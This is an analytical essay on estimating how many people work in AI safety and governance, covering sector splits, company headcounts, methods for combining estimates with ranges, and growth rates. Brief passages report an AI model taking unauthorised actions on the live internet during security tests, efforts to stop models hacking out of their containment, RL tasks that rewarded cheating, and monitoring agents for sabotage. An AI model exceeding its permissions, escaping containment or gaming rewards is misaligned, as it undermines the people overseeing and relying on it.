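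Very small groups are hard to classify as start-ups or nonprofits because their legal form isn't always obvious. Nineteen of the nonprofits have five or fewer FTEs each, for a total of 61. If a third of those people worked for start-ups instead, the start-up share would rise from 12% to about 15%. None of these choices changes the order of the two largest groups, nonprofits and universities.

Anyone counting researchers for 2026 would have to decide how to classify safety staff at the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the foundation planned to invest at least $1 billion within a year, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to the foundation, leads that work. His staff would belong under nonprofits by legal form, but someone using the split to judge how many researchers are independent of the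 companies would want to count them under OpenAI.

### The governance list

Government bodies account for 85 of the 489 governance FTEs: 50 at the European AI Office, 25 at the UK institute and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Two Chinese entries might also count as government. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (5 FTEs) could plausibly be classed as a government body, a university or a nonprofit, since its founding dean also holds a chair at Renmin University. The China AI Safety and Development Association (10 FTEs) is a network with no staff of its own. Counting both as government would raise the total to 100, or 20% of governance FTEs.

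Nearly half of the universities' 53 FTEs are at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre, where a staff member thought only about a quarter of the work was relevant. Counting only a quarter of the centre's FTEs would reduce the universities' total to about 34.

The companies' 4% share of governance FTEs is almost certainly too low. McAleese counted 10 each at OpenAI and DeepMind but included no governance row for Anthropic, which lists a Societal Impacts team that works closely with its policy team. Adding 10 for Anthropic would raise the companies' share to 6%, still leaving most of the governance FTEs in his count at nonprofits and public bodies.

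### DeepMind's safety team

In his list of technical AI safety researchers, McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 40, DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. He inferred these numbers partly from publications and said he could be underestimating those for Anthropic and DeepMind.

DeepMind is the only one of the four for which an insider has publicly given a number. In August 2024, its safety researchers published an overview of their work, and a reader asked how large the AGI alignment and frontier safety teams were. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) One of the researchers replied that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where you draw the boundaries. Even the figure of 50 excluded people who worked on the safety of present-day products or on adversarial robustness (making models harder to trick).

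McAleese's September 2025 estimate of 30 people is therefore at the bottom of a range that was already a year old. The teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in the first part of 2024. Another year of growth at 37% would have brought them to between 41 and 69 people, which is consistent with the commenter's estimate of over 40. That growth rate may be too high. In its 2025 hiring notice, Google DeepMind called people its biggest bottleneck but warned that if a team grows by much more than 25% in a short time, each extra person can make things worse. At 25% growth, the range would be about 38 to 63.

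The same notice shows why publications are a poor guide to team size. DeepMind estimated that it published about as many papers on AGI safety as Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, although Anthropic probably had a substantially larger safety team. An estimate based on papers would have put the two teams at about the same size, and McAleese's estimates of 40 and 30 aren't far from that.

About ten members of DeepMind's team did substantial mentoring, and over a year they supervised around 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Counting every author on those papers would greatly overstate the team's size. Author counts can also understate it, because much of the team's other work is never published. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that this includes most of the team's work on mitigations and its recent experimental work on debate, a method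 in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a weaker judge can spot errors.

It has also become harder to say who is on the team. In 2024 DeepMind's safety team did much of the company's frontier safety work itself. By July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, that work had spread across "a huge number of teams across Google". The safety team now works with the engineers who train Gemini, and with Google's security staff, who helped build monitoring for the AI agents Google uses internally. If a Gemini engineer spends two days a week on a safety fix, a count based on team pages will miss 0.4 of an FTE.

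At least three counts of Google DeepMind's safety researchers are possible. The narrowest covers only the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which Google DeepMind says focuses on more severe harms from more advanced AI than the rest of the company does. A wider count would follow Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in an online directory of AI safety research. The entry lists a mitigations group whose tasks include banning accounts and training models to refuse requests. The widest count would add a share of everyone at Google who contributes to frontier safety. Only the narrowest count resembles what McAleese was trying to measure.

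### Anthropic, OpenAI and the rest

The best available figures for the other companies come from the Glass.ai crawl, which found 373 safety staff at four companies. Olson (2026) calls the staffing figures a rough estimate in her Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, adds that about 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Anthropic had 119, which leaves about 50 at DeepMind.

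| Company | McAleese, technical FTEs, 2025 | Glass.ai, people, 2026 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | 119 | probably a much larger team than DeepMind's (DeepMind, February 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | about 50, by subtraction | 30 to 50 in August 2024 |
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 | probably similar to DeepMind's team until people began to leave (DeepMind, February 2025) |
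| Meta | 5 | not covered | none |
| xAI | no row | 2 or 3 | no evidence of a meaningful safety team (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) |

The DeepMind figure gives some support to the crawl because it falls within the range implied by the insider's answer. However, the figure was calculated by subtraction and depends on a round number, 200.

Anthropic's 119 also fits better than 40 with DeepMind's belief that Anthropic's team was substantially larger than its own. McAleese filed all 40 under interpretability, but Anthropic has several other teams that do safety work, including the Frontier Red Team, which studies what the newest models could mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. The 40 either omits those teams or, if it includes them, looks small for a company that had around 3,000 employees by May 2026, according to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart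 published by The Information. The 119 would be about 4% of that workforce.

OpenAI has by far the largest gap, with about 13 people in the crawl for each FTE in McAleese's technical row. Adding his 10 governance FTEs still leaves a ratio of eight to one. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of safety work. Glass.ai included people who protect users' mental health, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that tests for emotional reliance and self-harm are now among its standard pre-launch checks. Someone who runs those tests does safety work in the ordinary sense but wouldn't count under a definition based on human extinction. A narrow count in the tens and a broad count of 200 could both be right for OpenAI, and only the company could say how many of its staff meet the broad definition but not the narrow one.

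Omitting xAI changes the technical list's total very little. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, so the institute may have missed people who do safety work, but the crawl also found only two or three.

Other omissions may matter more. The technical list has rows for only four of the nine companies the institute graded. Besides xAI, it leaves out Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek in China, and Mistral in France. The institute credits Z.ai with some safety research that it built into its products, and describes two teams at Alibaba Cloud, one working on the company's Qwen models and a separate security team. The implied count of zero is therefore too low for at least these two companies. Microsoft and Amazon have no rows either.

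The fall in the big companies' share of the count also suggests that the company rows are too low. In McAleese's 2022 list, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had 55 of the 197 technical researchers at named organisations, or 28%. In 2025 the same three companies had 85 of 604, or 14%. Their share could have fallen this steeply because McAleese got better at finding small organisations while his information about the big companies stayed as limited as before. But their share of the field could also really have halved, because many nonprofits and start-ups appeared in between and OpenAI lost safety staff.

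### Staff at government institutes

Across both lists, government bodies have 136 FTEs, more than half of them at the UK AI Security Institute. Without the institute, the only government employee among the 554 people in technical safety would be one at ARIA, a British agency that funds research.

The figures in every row except ARIA's are round, so they are probably guesses. The government share is most sensitive to an error in the UK row. If the institute had 100 technical FTEs instead of 50, governments would account for 15% of the technical list, and if it had 25, they would account for about 4%.

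McAleese also classified these bodies' work inconsistently. He split the UK institute two to one between technical work and governance, but put the US centre entirely under governance, although it tests AI models too. Splitting its 10 FTEs in the same ratio would move about 7 to the technical list. The European AI Office may need a similar split, since enforcing rules on advanced models requires people who understand how the models work.

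McAleese classified all of the UK institute's technical staff under evaluations, although they do a wide range of work. In August 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during its own cybersecurity tests of the model. The institute also worked with DeepMind on the practical problems of monitoring AI agents for signs of sabotage.

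People also move between sectors. Google DeepMind says former members of its safety team now work at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK institute, among other places. A move from a company to the institute changes the split but not the total, as long as both employers' staff pages are up to date.

Government staffing should be the easiest part of the count to improve. Public bodies answer to legislatures and, in many countries, must respond to freedom-of-information requests. They also have much less commercial reason than OpenAI to keep staff numbers secret. An estimator could ask each institute for its total staff, the number in technical roles, and whether either figure includes contractors and people on loan from universities or companies.

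### Security engineers at Anthropic

Who counts as safety staff at a company can change quickly. In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), the company temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

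Those 150 engineers are nearly four times the 40 people listed for Anthropic. Adding them would raise the technical total from 604 to 754 and the four companies' share of it from 15% to 32%.

Part of the work does seem to belong in a count of AI safety. Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from well-resourced thieves, and to stop its own models from hacking their way out of its systems. So it blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, tightened the isolated environments in which it runs models, and cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to the weights. If a nonprofit published research on how to do these things, McAleese would probably have counted the people who wrote it, since he counted 21 FTEs at organisations in his "AI security" category.

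Some of the work covered by Anthropic's count of 150 people looks like ordinary engineering. Any large software company works on reliability and customer privacy, even if its products pose no risk of catastrophe. Anthropic gave no breakdown of the 150, so outsiders can't tell how many worked on containing models and how many on keeping the service running.

The date of the count also matters. A snapshot taken in May would have included 150 extra people, while one taken in September would have included few or none. If all 150 worked on the effort for three months, they would add about 38 FTEs to the year's count, or fewer if the reliability and privacy work were excluded. Adding 38 FTEs, roughly the number already in Anthropic's row, would raise the companies' share to 20%.

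The work of people beyond the 150 also changed that April, when Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. These environments are the practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. The company had found that some tasks rewarded cheating, and it believes that training on such tasks makes models more willing to do harm. Two specialist teams rebuilt the system, while the people who had made the tasks tested and repaired them. The company flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems and reinstated them only after repairs. During that month, people who usually worked on making Claude more capable spent at least part of their time removing a cause of misalignment.

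It seems best to count permanent security staff whose main job is to contain models or protect their weights, but on a separate line. A note could give the number of staff transferred temporarily and the months they worked. Including them in the count could make a company's safety team appear to quadruple and then disappear within a few months.

### If the company rows are too low

Suppose the four companies had 300 technical safety FTEs between them instead of 90. The 300 is purely illustrative and isn't an estimate of their true size. Everyone else on the technical list comes to 514 FTEs, so the total would be 814, and the companies' share would be

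300 ÷ (514 + 300) = 37%

The next table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Technical safety FTEs at the companies | Technical total | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|
| 90, McAleese's figure | 604 | 15% |
| 150 | 664 | 23% |
| 300, illustrative | 814 | 37% |
| 378, Glass.ai's 373 plus Meta's 5 | 892 | 42% |
| 514 | 1,028 | 50% |

The figure of 378 combines headcounts with full-time equivalents and includes two or three at xAI. It probably includes some policy staff, who belong in the other list, and certainly includes people whom a narrow definition of safety would exclude. Still, it is the only row besides McAleese's that is based on any data. On that evidence, companies could employ well over a third of the people in technical safety, more than twice the share in McAleese's list.

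That assumes the count of the other 514 is right, but the universities' part of it is probably too low as well. If the companies have 300 FTEs and the list also includes the 1,170 academics from the illustrative calculation for neighbouring fields, the total would be 1,984, more than three times the total in McAleese's list. The companies' share would fall back to 15%, the same as in that list.

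## Combining estimates and stating a range

Someone with several defensible totals can combine them into one figure with a range. Hilton did this for 80,000 Hours in December 2022 and posted the method the following month. He had three estimates of the number of FTEs, each with a 90% interval, a range he thought had a 90% chance of containing the true number.

| Input | Technical FTEs | 90% interval | Governance FTEs | 90% interval |
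|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 | 76 to 536 | 151 | 51 to 359 |
| Leech's method | 580 | 125 to 1,848 | 100 | 48 to 268 |
| McAleese's 2022 list | 267 | 110 to 552 | 81 | 36 to 193 |

An average only makes sense if the estimates measure the same thing, so Hilton first adjusted all three to fit his own definition of direct work. He split the organisations in Leech's estimate into technical and governance groups, changed Leech's figures for the relevant share of computer science, and added academics from other subjects.

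### The geometric mean

Hilton then took the geometric mean of the three estimates. To get the geometric mean of three numbers, multiply them together and take the cube root:

technical: ∛(196 × 580 × 267) ≈ 312

governance: ∛(151 × 100 × 81) ≈ 107

The sum is 419, which Hilton published as about 400 people, three-quarters of them in technical work.

The geometric mean suits estimates that differ by multiples. Suppose one person guesses 100 and another guesses 900. The ordinary average is 500, which is five times the low guess but just over half the high one. The geometric mean is 300, which is three times the low guess and a third of the high one. It treats the two guesses equally if being too high by a factor of three is as bad as being too low by a factor of three. That is a sensible assumption when the count is used to judge neglectedness, because the relative size of the error is what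 matters there.

Other ways of combining Hilton's inputs give somewhat different answers. Totals in the next table are to the nearest ten.

| Method | Technical | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean, as Hilton did it | 312 | 107 | 420 |
| Ordinary average | 348 | 111 | 460 |
| Middle value | 267 | 100 | 370 |
| Geometric mean without Leech's method | 229 | 111 | 340 |
| Geometric mean, with more weight on narrower intervals | 276 | 104 | 380 |
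| Geometric mean, with the two lists sharing one vote | 364 | 105 | 470 |

Leech's method has by far the most influence on the combined estimate. Dropping it lowers the technical figure by more than a quarter and the total to about 340.

It isn't obvious how much weight Leech's method should get. Its technical estimate has the widest interval of the three, which is a reason to give it less than a third of the weight. The fifth row shows the result of weighting each input by one over the square of its interval's width on a logarithmic scale. But AI Watch and McAleese's list are both lists of organisations, and they overlap substantially. If they count as one piece of evidence, Leech's method should get half the weight, and the total rises to 470. Hilton's equal weights are a reasonable compromise, and the total stays at "about 400" under most of these choices. The width of the interval deserves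 more attention than the choice of weights.

### Lognormal intervals

Hilton combined the intervals by assuming that each estimate was approximately lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The true number is then as likely to be more than double the middle value as less than half of it. An ordinary bell curve centred on 400 and reaching up to 1,000 would also reach down to minus 200, which is impossible for a headcount.

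The middle of a lognormal interval is the square root of the product of its two ends. For 200 to 1,000, that is about 447, a little above the calculated total of 419.

The inputs don't fit a lognormal distribution exactly. Hilton called his central figures means, and a lognormal mean is higher than the median because a few very high possibilities pull it up. AI Watch's technical interval implies a median of 202 and a mean of 241, but Hilton gave 196. The interval for Leech's method implies a median of 481 and a mean of 672, but Hilton gave 580. Using the implied medians for all three technical inputs would give a combined estimate of 288 instead of 312, and using the implied means would give 356. These differences are small for an estimate whose upper limit is five times its lower limit.

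How much the combined interval should narrow depends on whether the inputs make the same mistakes. Each technical interval extends from its middle by a factor equal to the square root of the upper limit divided by the lower one. The factors are 2.7 for AI Watch, 3.8 for Leech's method and 2.2 for McAleese's list. If all three are wrong in the same direction to the same degree, averaging doesn't help, and the combined factor is simply their geometric mean, about 2.8. If their errors are independent, some of them cancel. In logarithms, the three factors are 0.98, 1.35 and 0.81, and the combined one is

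√(0.98² + 1.35² + 0.81²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.62

which is a factor of about 1.85. The technical estimate of 312 would then have a range of about 170 to 580, compared with 110 to 890 if the errors move together.

Doing the same for governance and adding the two gives these ranges for the total:

| Assumption | 90% interval for the total |
|---|---|
| All errors independent | about 260 to 700 |
| Hilton's published interval | 200 to 1,000 |
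| All errors move together | about 150 to 1,150 |

Hilton's post gives no figure for how closely he thought the errors were related. His published interval lies between the two extremes, which seems about right.

### Why agreement between the inputs is weak evidence

AI Watch gives a total of 347 FTEs and McAleese's list gives 348, but AI Watch has 71 fewer technical FTEs and 70 more governance FTEs. The totals are close only because these differences nearly cancel, so neither confirms the other.

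The three inputs would not be independent even if they agreed in detail. They cover many of the same organisations, including OpenAI. Hilton also applied his own definition of direct work to each of them, and he adjusted McAleese's categories to make them consistent with the other two estimates. If his definition was too strict, all three inputs are too low, and averaging them can't reveal the error.

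A standard formula shows how quickly this kind of overlap uses up the benefit of having several estimates. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the errors of any two estimates, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Then *n* equally good estimates are worth

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With three estimates and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.5. With a correlation of 0.8 it is about 1.15, so the second and third estimates add almost nothing.

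Nobody has measured *ρ* for counts of AI safety researchers, but *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) measured it for a different workforce. The team, which included Leech, estimated how many people at IT consultancies could do technical machine learning research, hoping that some might be hired for AI safety projects. They found 403 suitable firms with about 3.27 million employees in total. They used three keyword filters and three language models to judge LinkedIn profiles, but had only the keyword results for the largest firms.

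Two people had already labelled 585 profiles by hand, so the team could measure how often each method was wrong and how often two methods were wrong about the same person. Their model gives less weight to agreement between methods that tend to share mistakes. It put the number of qualified people at 1,121, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. The upper limit is more than twelve times the lower one. Hilton's range of 200 to 1,000 is a 90% interval, which should be wider than an 80% one, yet its upper limit is only five times its lower one, and he had far less data. The two counts aren't equally hard, since only about one consultancy employee in 2,900 qualified, but the comparison is a reason to doubt that Hilton's range was too wide.

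Even this approach can give a confident wrong answer, because an interval only allows for the errors its makers thought to include. When Schons and colleagues tried it on Anthropic, they estimated that 9 of its 2,000 employees were machine learning researchers, with an interval of 1 to 26, and called this implausibly low. Their statistical model started from assumptions about how rare such people are at consultancies, and no language model had read the Anthropic profiles.

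### Adding up McAleese's ranges

The same problem arises when an estimator adds up the estimates for organisations in a single list. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* gives a 95% interval for each of its 22 technical rows. McAleese added the lower bounds to get 99 and the upper bounds to get 558, with a central total of 277.

Adding the bounds this way assumes that every row is wrong in the same direction. If the rows were independent and each had a 2.5% chance of being at or below its lower bound, the chance that all 22 would be is 0.025²², or about 1 in 10³⁵. The range of 99 to 558 would then be much too wide for a 95% interval.

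For independent errors, a better method is to square each row's distance from its estimate to its bound, add up the squares and take the square root:

| Row | Estimate | Distance down | Squared | Distance up | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 80 | 65 | 4,225 | 70 | 4,900 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 25 | 20 | 400 | 25 | 625 |
| DeepMind | 20 | 15 | 225 | 40 | 1,600 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 15 | 225 | 30 | 900 |
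| Anthropic | 15 | 10 | 100 | 25 | 625 |
| Remaining 17 rows | 117 | 53 | 241 | 91 | 835 |
| **Total** | **277** | **178** | **5,416** | **281** | **9,485** |

lower limit: 277 − √5,416 ≈ 203

upper limit: 277 + √9,485 ≈ 374

This gives a range of roughly 200 to 375. The method is approximate, because in many rows the upper limit is further from the estimate than the lower limit is. If each estimate is a median, accounting for this would raise both ends of the combined range by about 10.

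The squared distances also show where better information would narrow the range most. The "Other" row contributes 78% of the squared distance on the low side and 52% on the high side. If McAleese had known that row exactly, the range would have shrunk to about 240 to 345. Knowing the 17 smallest rows exactly would hardly have changed the original range.

The rows weren't fully independent, though, because one person estimated all of them with one definition of safety work and one way of reading staff pages. If McAleese counted too many graduate students, for example, that inflated his figure for the Center for Human-Compatible AI and probably those for several professors' groups. But knowing too little about Anthropic wouldn't make him wrong about a small nonprofit whose staff page he had just checked. Because only some of the error is shared, the right range lies between the two calculations.

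If the errors in any two rows have a correlation of *ρ*, the squared distance to each limit is

(1 − *ρ*) × (sum of squared distances) + *ρ* × (sum of distances)²

| Correlation between rows | Range for technical researchers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 203 to 374 |
| 0.1 | 187 to 405 |
| 0.3 | 162 to 451 |
| 0.5 | 141 to 487 |
| 1 | 99 to 558 |

Raising the correlation between the rows' errors from 0 to 0.3 increases the width of the range from 171 people to 289, because errors shared across the 22 rows don't cancel out as independent errors mostly do.

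The technical interval that Hilton gave for McAleese's list, 110 to 552, is very close to the summed bounds. He seems to have carried over the assumption that all the rows err together, while treating a 95% range as a 90% one. (None of these ranges allows for organisations missing from the list.)

### When more work stops helping

Hilton spent about two days on his estimate. He said he stopped there because he didn't expect further work to change anyone's decisions, and because the errors in the underlying data seemed large and hard to reduce. He added that he would still have to make subjective judgements about what counts as direct work on existential risk, however long he spent.

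He also hoped that his mistakes would roughly cancel out, as people usually do with quick estimates. That is reasonable for misjudgements about individual organisations, but not for the definition, which affects every organisation at once.

Hilton's earlier estimate of 300 took three to four hours and had an interval of 100 to 1,500. Spending more time on the later estimate of 400 made it somewhat more precise, cutting the ratio between the upper and lower limits from 15 to 5. The technical estimate rose from 200 to 300, while the governance estimate stayed at 100. Hilton attributed the rise to better estimation, not growth, and thought the field was highly neglected on either figure.

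Whether that precision is enough depends on the question. Sanjay, a commenter on his post, asked whether 80,000 Hours would like the 400 to become 500 or 500,000. McAleese replied in 2025 that a few thousand FTEs seemed like the minimum. Hilton's range of 200 to 1,000 is precise enough for that standard, because every number in it falls short. The standard is harder to apply to the current figures, because a field of 1,100 would still be too small, but one of 4,000, the top of Kidd's range, might already be big enough.

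### No interval for 2025

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives no interval for its technical list, its non-technical list or the total of 1,100. Of the higher figures published since, Qureshi's is "a few thousand" with no range, and Kidd's is a range with no stated probability, so readers can't tell whether he meant a 50% or a 95% interval.

Averaging the published totals to fill this gap would be a mistake, because they cover different work. The geometric mean of 1,100 and 3,000, for example, is about 1,800, but the two numbers don't count the same thing. Hilton at least converted his inputs to a common definition before averaging them.

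A small survey would be more useful. An estimator could pick 20 organisations at random from the 2025 technical list, ask each for its FTEs under one written definition, and compare the answers with McAleese's entries, much as Schons and colleagues checked their methods against hand-labelled profiles. Random selection matters because readers mostly write in about entries that look wrong to them. If the 20 answers totalled 20% more than his entries for the same organisations, that would suggest a shared error, and the estimator should raise the technical total from 604 to about 725. The variation around that 20% would show the size of the separate errors in individual entries, most of which would cancel out across the 66 active rows. The estimator would need a separate allowance for organisations missing from the list.

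## Measuring growth

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese estimated that the number of technical researchers had grown by 28% a year since 2000. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put growth at 21% a year for technical FTEs and about 30% for non-technical ones. Together, these rates suggest that growth in technical research has slowed and that governance is growing a little faster.

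His totals give a different picture. The yearly growth rate between two totals is

(later total ÷ earlier total)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

so for technical researchers it is (604 ÷ 277)^(1/3) − 1, or 30%.

| Total compared | 2022 | 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, sum of the rows | 277 | 604 | 30% |
| Technical, rounded | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical, sum of the rows | 86 | 489 | 78% |
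| Non-technical, rounded | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Both, sum of the rows | 363 | 1,093 | 44% |
| Both, rounded | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

For governance, the totals imply a growth rate more than twice the published one. The published rates span 15 years or more and depend on staff numbers that McAleese reconstructed. The totals span only three years and come from two lists with different coverage.

### Fitting a curve

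If a field grows by the same percentage *g* every year, its size after *t* years is

*N* = *N*₀ × (1 + *g*)^*t*

where *N*₀ is its size at the start. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

ln *N* = ln *N*₀ + *t* × ln(1 + *g*)

An estimator can therefore plot the logarithm of each year's total, fit a line to the points, and read *g* off its slope. The fit uses every year, so one odd total matters less than in a comparison of two dates. But early years count as much as recent ones. An increase from 50 people to 100 has the same effect on the line as an increase from 300 to 600, even though the first might come from an error in a single row.

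McAleese found that an exponential curve fit the technical data best, but that a straight line fit the non-technical data well. He gave the straight line's growth rate as about 30% a year, but a straight line can't have a constant percentage rate. It adds the same number of people each year, so the percentage growth falls as the total rises.

The line that best fits his non-technical table adds about 33 FTEs a year. That was 35% growth between 2015 and 2016, but only 8% between 2024 and 2025. (The line also puts the number of people in governance below zero until 2013.)

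The 30% may be an average over the whole period. His table has 10 non-technical FTEs in 2010 and 489 in 2025, which is compound growth of 30% a year. If he calculated it this way, the rate depends heavily on the 2010 figure, which consists entirely of governance staff at DeepMind. With 5 people in 2010 the rate would be 36%, and with 20 it would be 24%.

### Filling in the past

Nobody counted the field every year, so McAleese had no real yearly totals to fit. He instead estimated each organisation's past size from its present size and founding date. This is a sensible shortcut, since founding dates are much easier to find than old staff lists, but it makes the growth rate depend on how he assumes organisations grow.

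In his 2022 model, each organisation grows steadily to its current size, whereas in his 2025 model it has that size from the start. The 2025 table lists DeepMind with 30 technical FTEs and a founding year of 2010, so the newer model includes 30 people doing technical safety research there in 2010.

A commenter who remembered the field in 2015 thought that at most 30 people worldwide were then doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high. The table gives 56: 30 at DeepMind, 10 each at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, 5 at GoodAI, and Roman Yampolskiy. Without DeepMind the total would be 26, which is consistent with the commenter's recollection.

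McAleese suggested that steady growth might be more realistic, though it would be wrong for organisations that grow quickly and then level off. To show how much the choice matters, the right-hand column below applies steady growth to his 2025 table, with each organisation growing in equal yearly steps to its listed size. The three closed groups reach that size in 2024, their last year.

| | Present size throughout | Equal yearly steps |
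|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs in 2010 | 50 | 9 |
| 2015 | 56 | 24 |
| 2016 | 108 | 33 |
| 2020 | 154 | 80 |
| 2022 | 386 | 185 |
| 2025 | 604 | 604 |
| Growth a year, fitted to 2010–2025 | 21% | 31% |
| Growth a year, 2022 to 2025 only | 16% | 48% |

The same list of organisations gives a growth rate of 21% or 31%, depending only on how the estimator fills in the figures for past years. Most of the apparent drop from McAleese's 28% to his 21% therefore seems to come from the change of method, and isn't evidence that technical research slowed down.

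McAleese's 2022 count of 197 people at the technical organisations he named provides a check on both methods. For the same organisations and year, the 2025 method gives 243 and equal steps give about 125, so the 2025 method came somewhat closer. Several young organisations, such as the Center for AI Safety and FAR, already had 10 people in the year McAleese gives for their founding, which is the pattern he had warned about. DeepMind's team seems to have grown much more gradually, so equal steps do better for 2015.

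A commenter on the 2025 post used the 21% figure to argue that safety research was growing more slowly than AI capabilities research, which the commenter estimated was growing 30% to 40% a year. That could be true, but the 21% figure isn't enough to show it, because another reasonable assumption raises it to 31%.

### Comparing the two lists

Comparing the lists row by row avoids back-casting, because McAleese made each set of estimates at the time. It also shows how much of the rise comes from organisations missing from the 2022 list.

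| | Technical, 2022 | Technical, 2025 | Non-technical, 2022 | Non-technical, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations named in 2022 | 197 | 223 | 76 | 166 |
| Organisations founded from 2023 on | none | 238 | none | 195 |
| Older organisations, newly listed | none | 143 | none | 128 |
| "Other" row | 80 | none | 10 | none |
| **Total** | **277** | **604** | **86** | **489** |

A few rows need matching by hand. Carnegie Mellon's Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab appears in 2025 under the name of its director, Vincent Conitzer. The Prague group on complex systems is listed as founded in 2023 in the newer table, but it was already on the older list, so it belongs in the top row. Four technical groups from 2022 count as zero in 2025 because McAleese marks three as closed and the fourth, Encultured AI, is no longer on the list.

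The top row measures like-for-like growth, meaning growth at organisations McAleese had already listed. For technical research, it is only 4% a year. Apart Research's growth from 4 FTEs to 30 equals the whole increase from 197 to 223, and the other organisations together had 193 in both years. The figure of 30 is one of McAleese's less certain entries because it replaced a duplicated row.

The established technical groups probably did not stop growing. DeepMind's safety teams grew by nearly 40% in 2023 alone, whereas McAleese's two figures for DeepMind, 20 and 30, imply growth of 14% a year. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's fall from 25 to 10 on the lists is also doubtful. The 4% figure probably reflects the roughness of the individual rows more than it reflects hiring.

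Dropping the four groups that closed or disappeared raises like-for-like growth to 10% a year (from 167 to 223), but this figure is biased upward because it covers only surviving groups. Neither rate measures the growth of the field, since people who leave an established group to start a new one are no longer counted in the top row.

In governance, like-for-like growth is 30% a year. The Centre for the Governance of AI added 30 FTEs, Epoch AI 16, and CSET and Open Philanthropy 10 each. Another 21 come from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre, where McAleese first counted only the relevant staff and later counted nearly everyone. Without that centre, the rate is 25%.

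### How much of the rise is wider listing

The 20 older technical organisations that McAleese added in 2025 have 143 FTEs, which is 44% of the net rise of 327. Listing more organisations explains at most that share of the rise, because some of these organisations were smaller in 2022 and some may not yet have been working on safety.

By contrast, the technical total would have risen more if McAleese had kept the "Other" row and its 80 people in 2025, though some of them are probably now listed separately. Stephen Byrnes, who has his own row in 2025 as one FTE, is a likely example.

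A fairer comparison leaves out the "Other" rows and accounts for how big the newly listed older organisations were in 2022. Nobody knows their sizes that year, but they could have been anywhere from roughly zero to their present size.

| Size of the older organisations in 2022 | Technical growth a year | Non-technical growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 45% | 86% |
| Half their 2025 size | 31% | 52% |
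| Their full 2025 size | 21% | 34% |

The middle row seems the most plausible, and for technical research it nearly matches the 30% implied by the totals. The match is partly luck, because adding the older organisations inflates the totals' growth rate about as much as dropping the "Other" row reduces it.

The totals overstate growth much more for governance, giving 78% compared with 52% under the middle assumption. McAleese also counted more campaigners in 2025 than in 2022, but leaving every advocacy organisation out of both lists only lowers the 52% to 49%.

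Governance grew faster than technical research in every row of the table. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* had the opposite impression, even for the last three years, but the lists don't support it. Much of the difference comes from three government bodies that did not exist in 2022. The European AI Office and the British and American institutes account for 85 of the 195 FTEs at new non-technical organisations. That number is uncertain because all three entries look like round guesses, but the jobs are new, so a better search in 2022 could not have found them.

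### Checking the 2022 forecast

McAleese's 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. He counted 604, so the forecast was 20% too low.

The growth rate did better than this suggests. Working back from 484 at 28% a year gives a starting point of

484 ÷ 1.28³ ≈ 231

for 2022. McAleese had counted 277 that year, but his curve used an older version of the list, which added up to 237. Starting from 277, the same growth rate would have given 581 for 2025, within 4% of the later count.

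The later count also covers more organisations than the forecast did. Excluding the 143 FTEs at older organisations missing from the 2022 list reduces it to 461. The forecasting model had included 50 people from the Alignment Forum, and adding 50 back gives 511. The forecast was only 5% below that figure. The model therefore did well over three years, although a forecaster who can choose among several fair comparisons afterwards will usually find one that makes the forecast look good.

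The forecast for organisations was much less accurate. McAleese estimated that the number of technical organisations was growing by 14% a year and would double from about 20 to 40 by 2029. By 2025 he listed 66 active ones. Even without the 20 older organisations that were new to the list, there were 46, so the field passed 40 about four years early. In his 2025 model, organisations grow by 24% a year and FTEs by 21%, which is consistent with many of the new groups being small.

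McAleese also forecast when the technical workforce would reach 1,000, giving 2028 in one part of the 2022 post and 2030 in another. If the workforce grew 30% a year from 604 in September 2025, it would reach 1,000 in the summer of 2027. At 21% a year, it would do so in the spring of 2028. These dates cover only the organisations McAleese can find, and the field may already have passed 1,000 by a broader definition.

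### Did growth slow in 2025?

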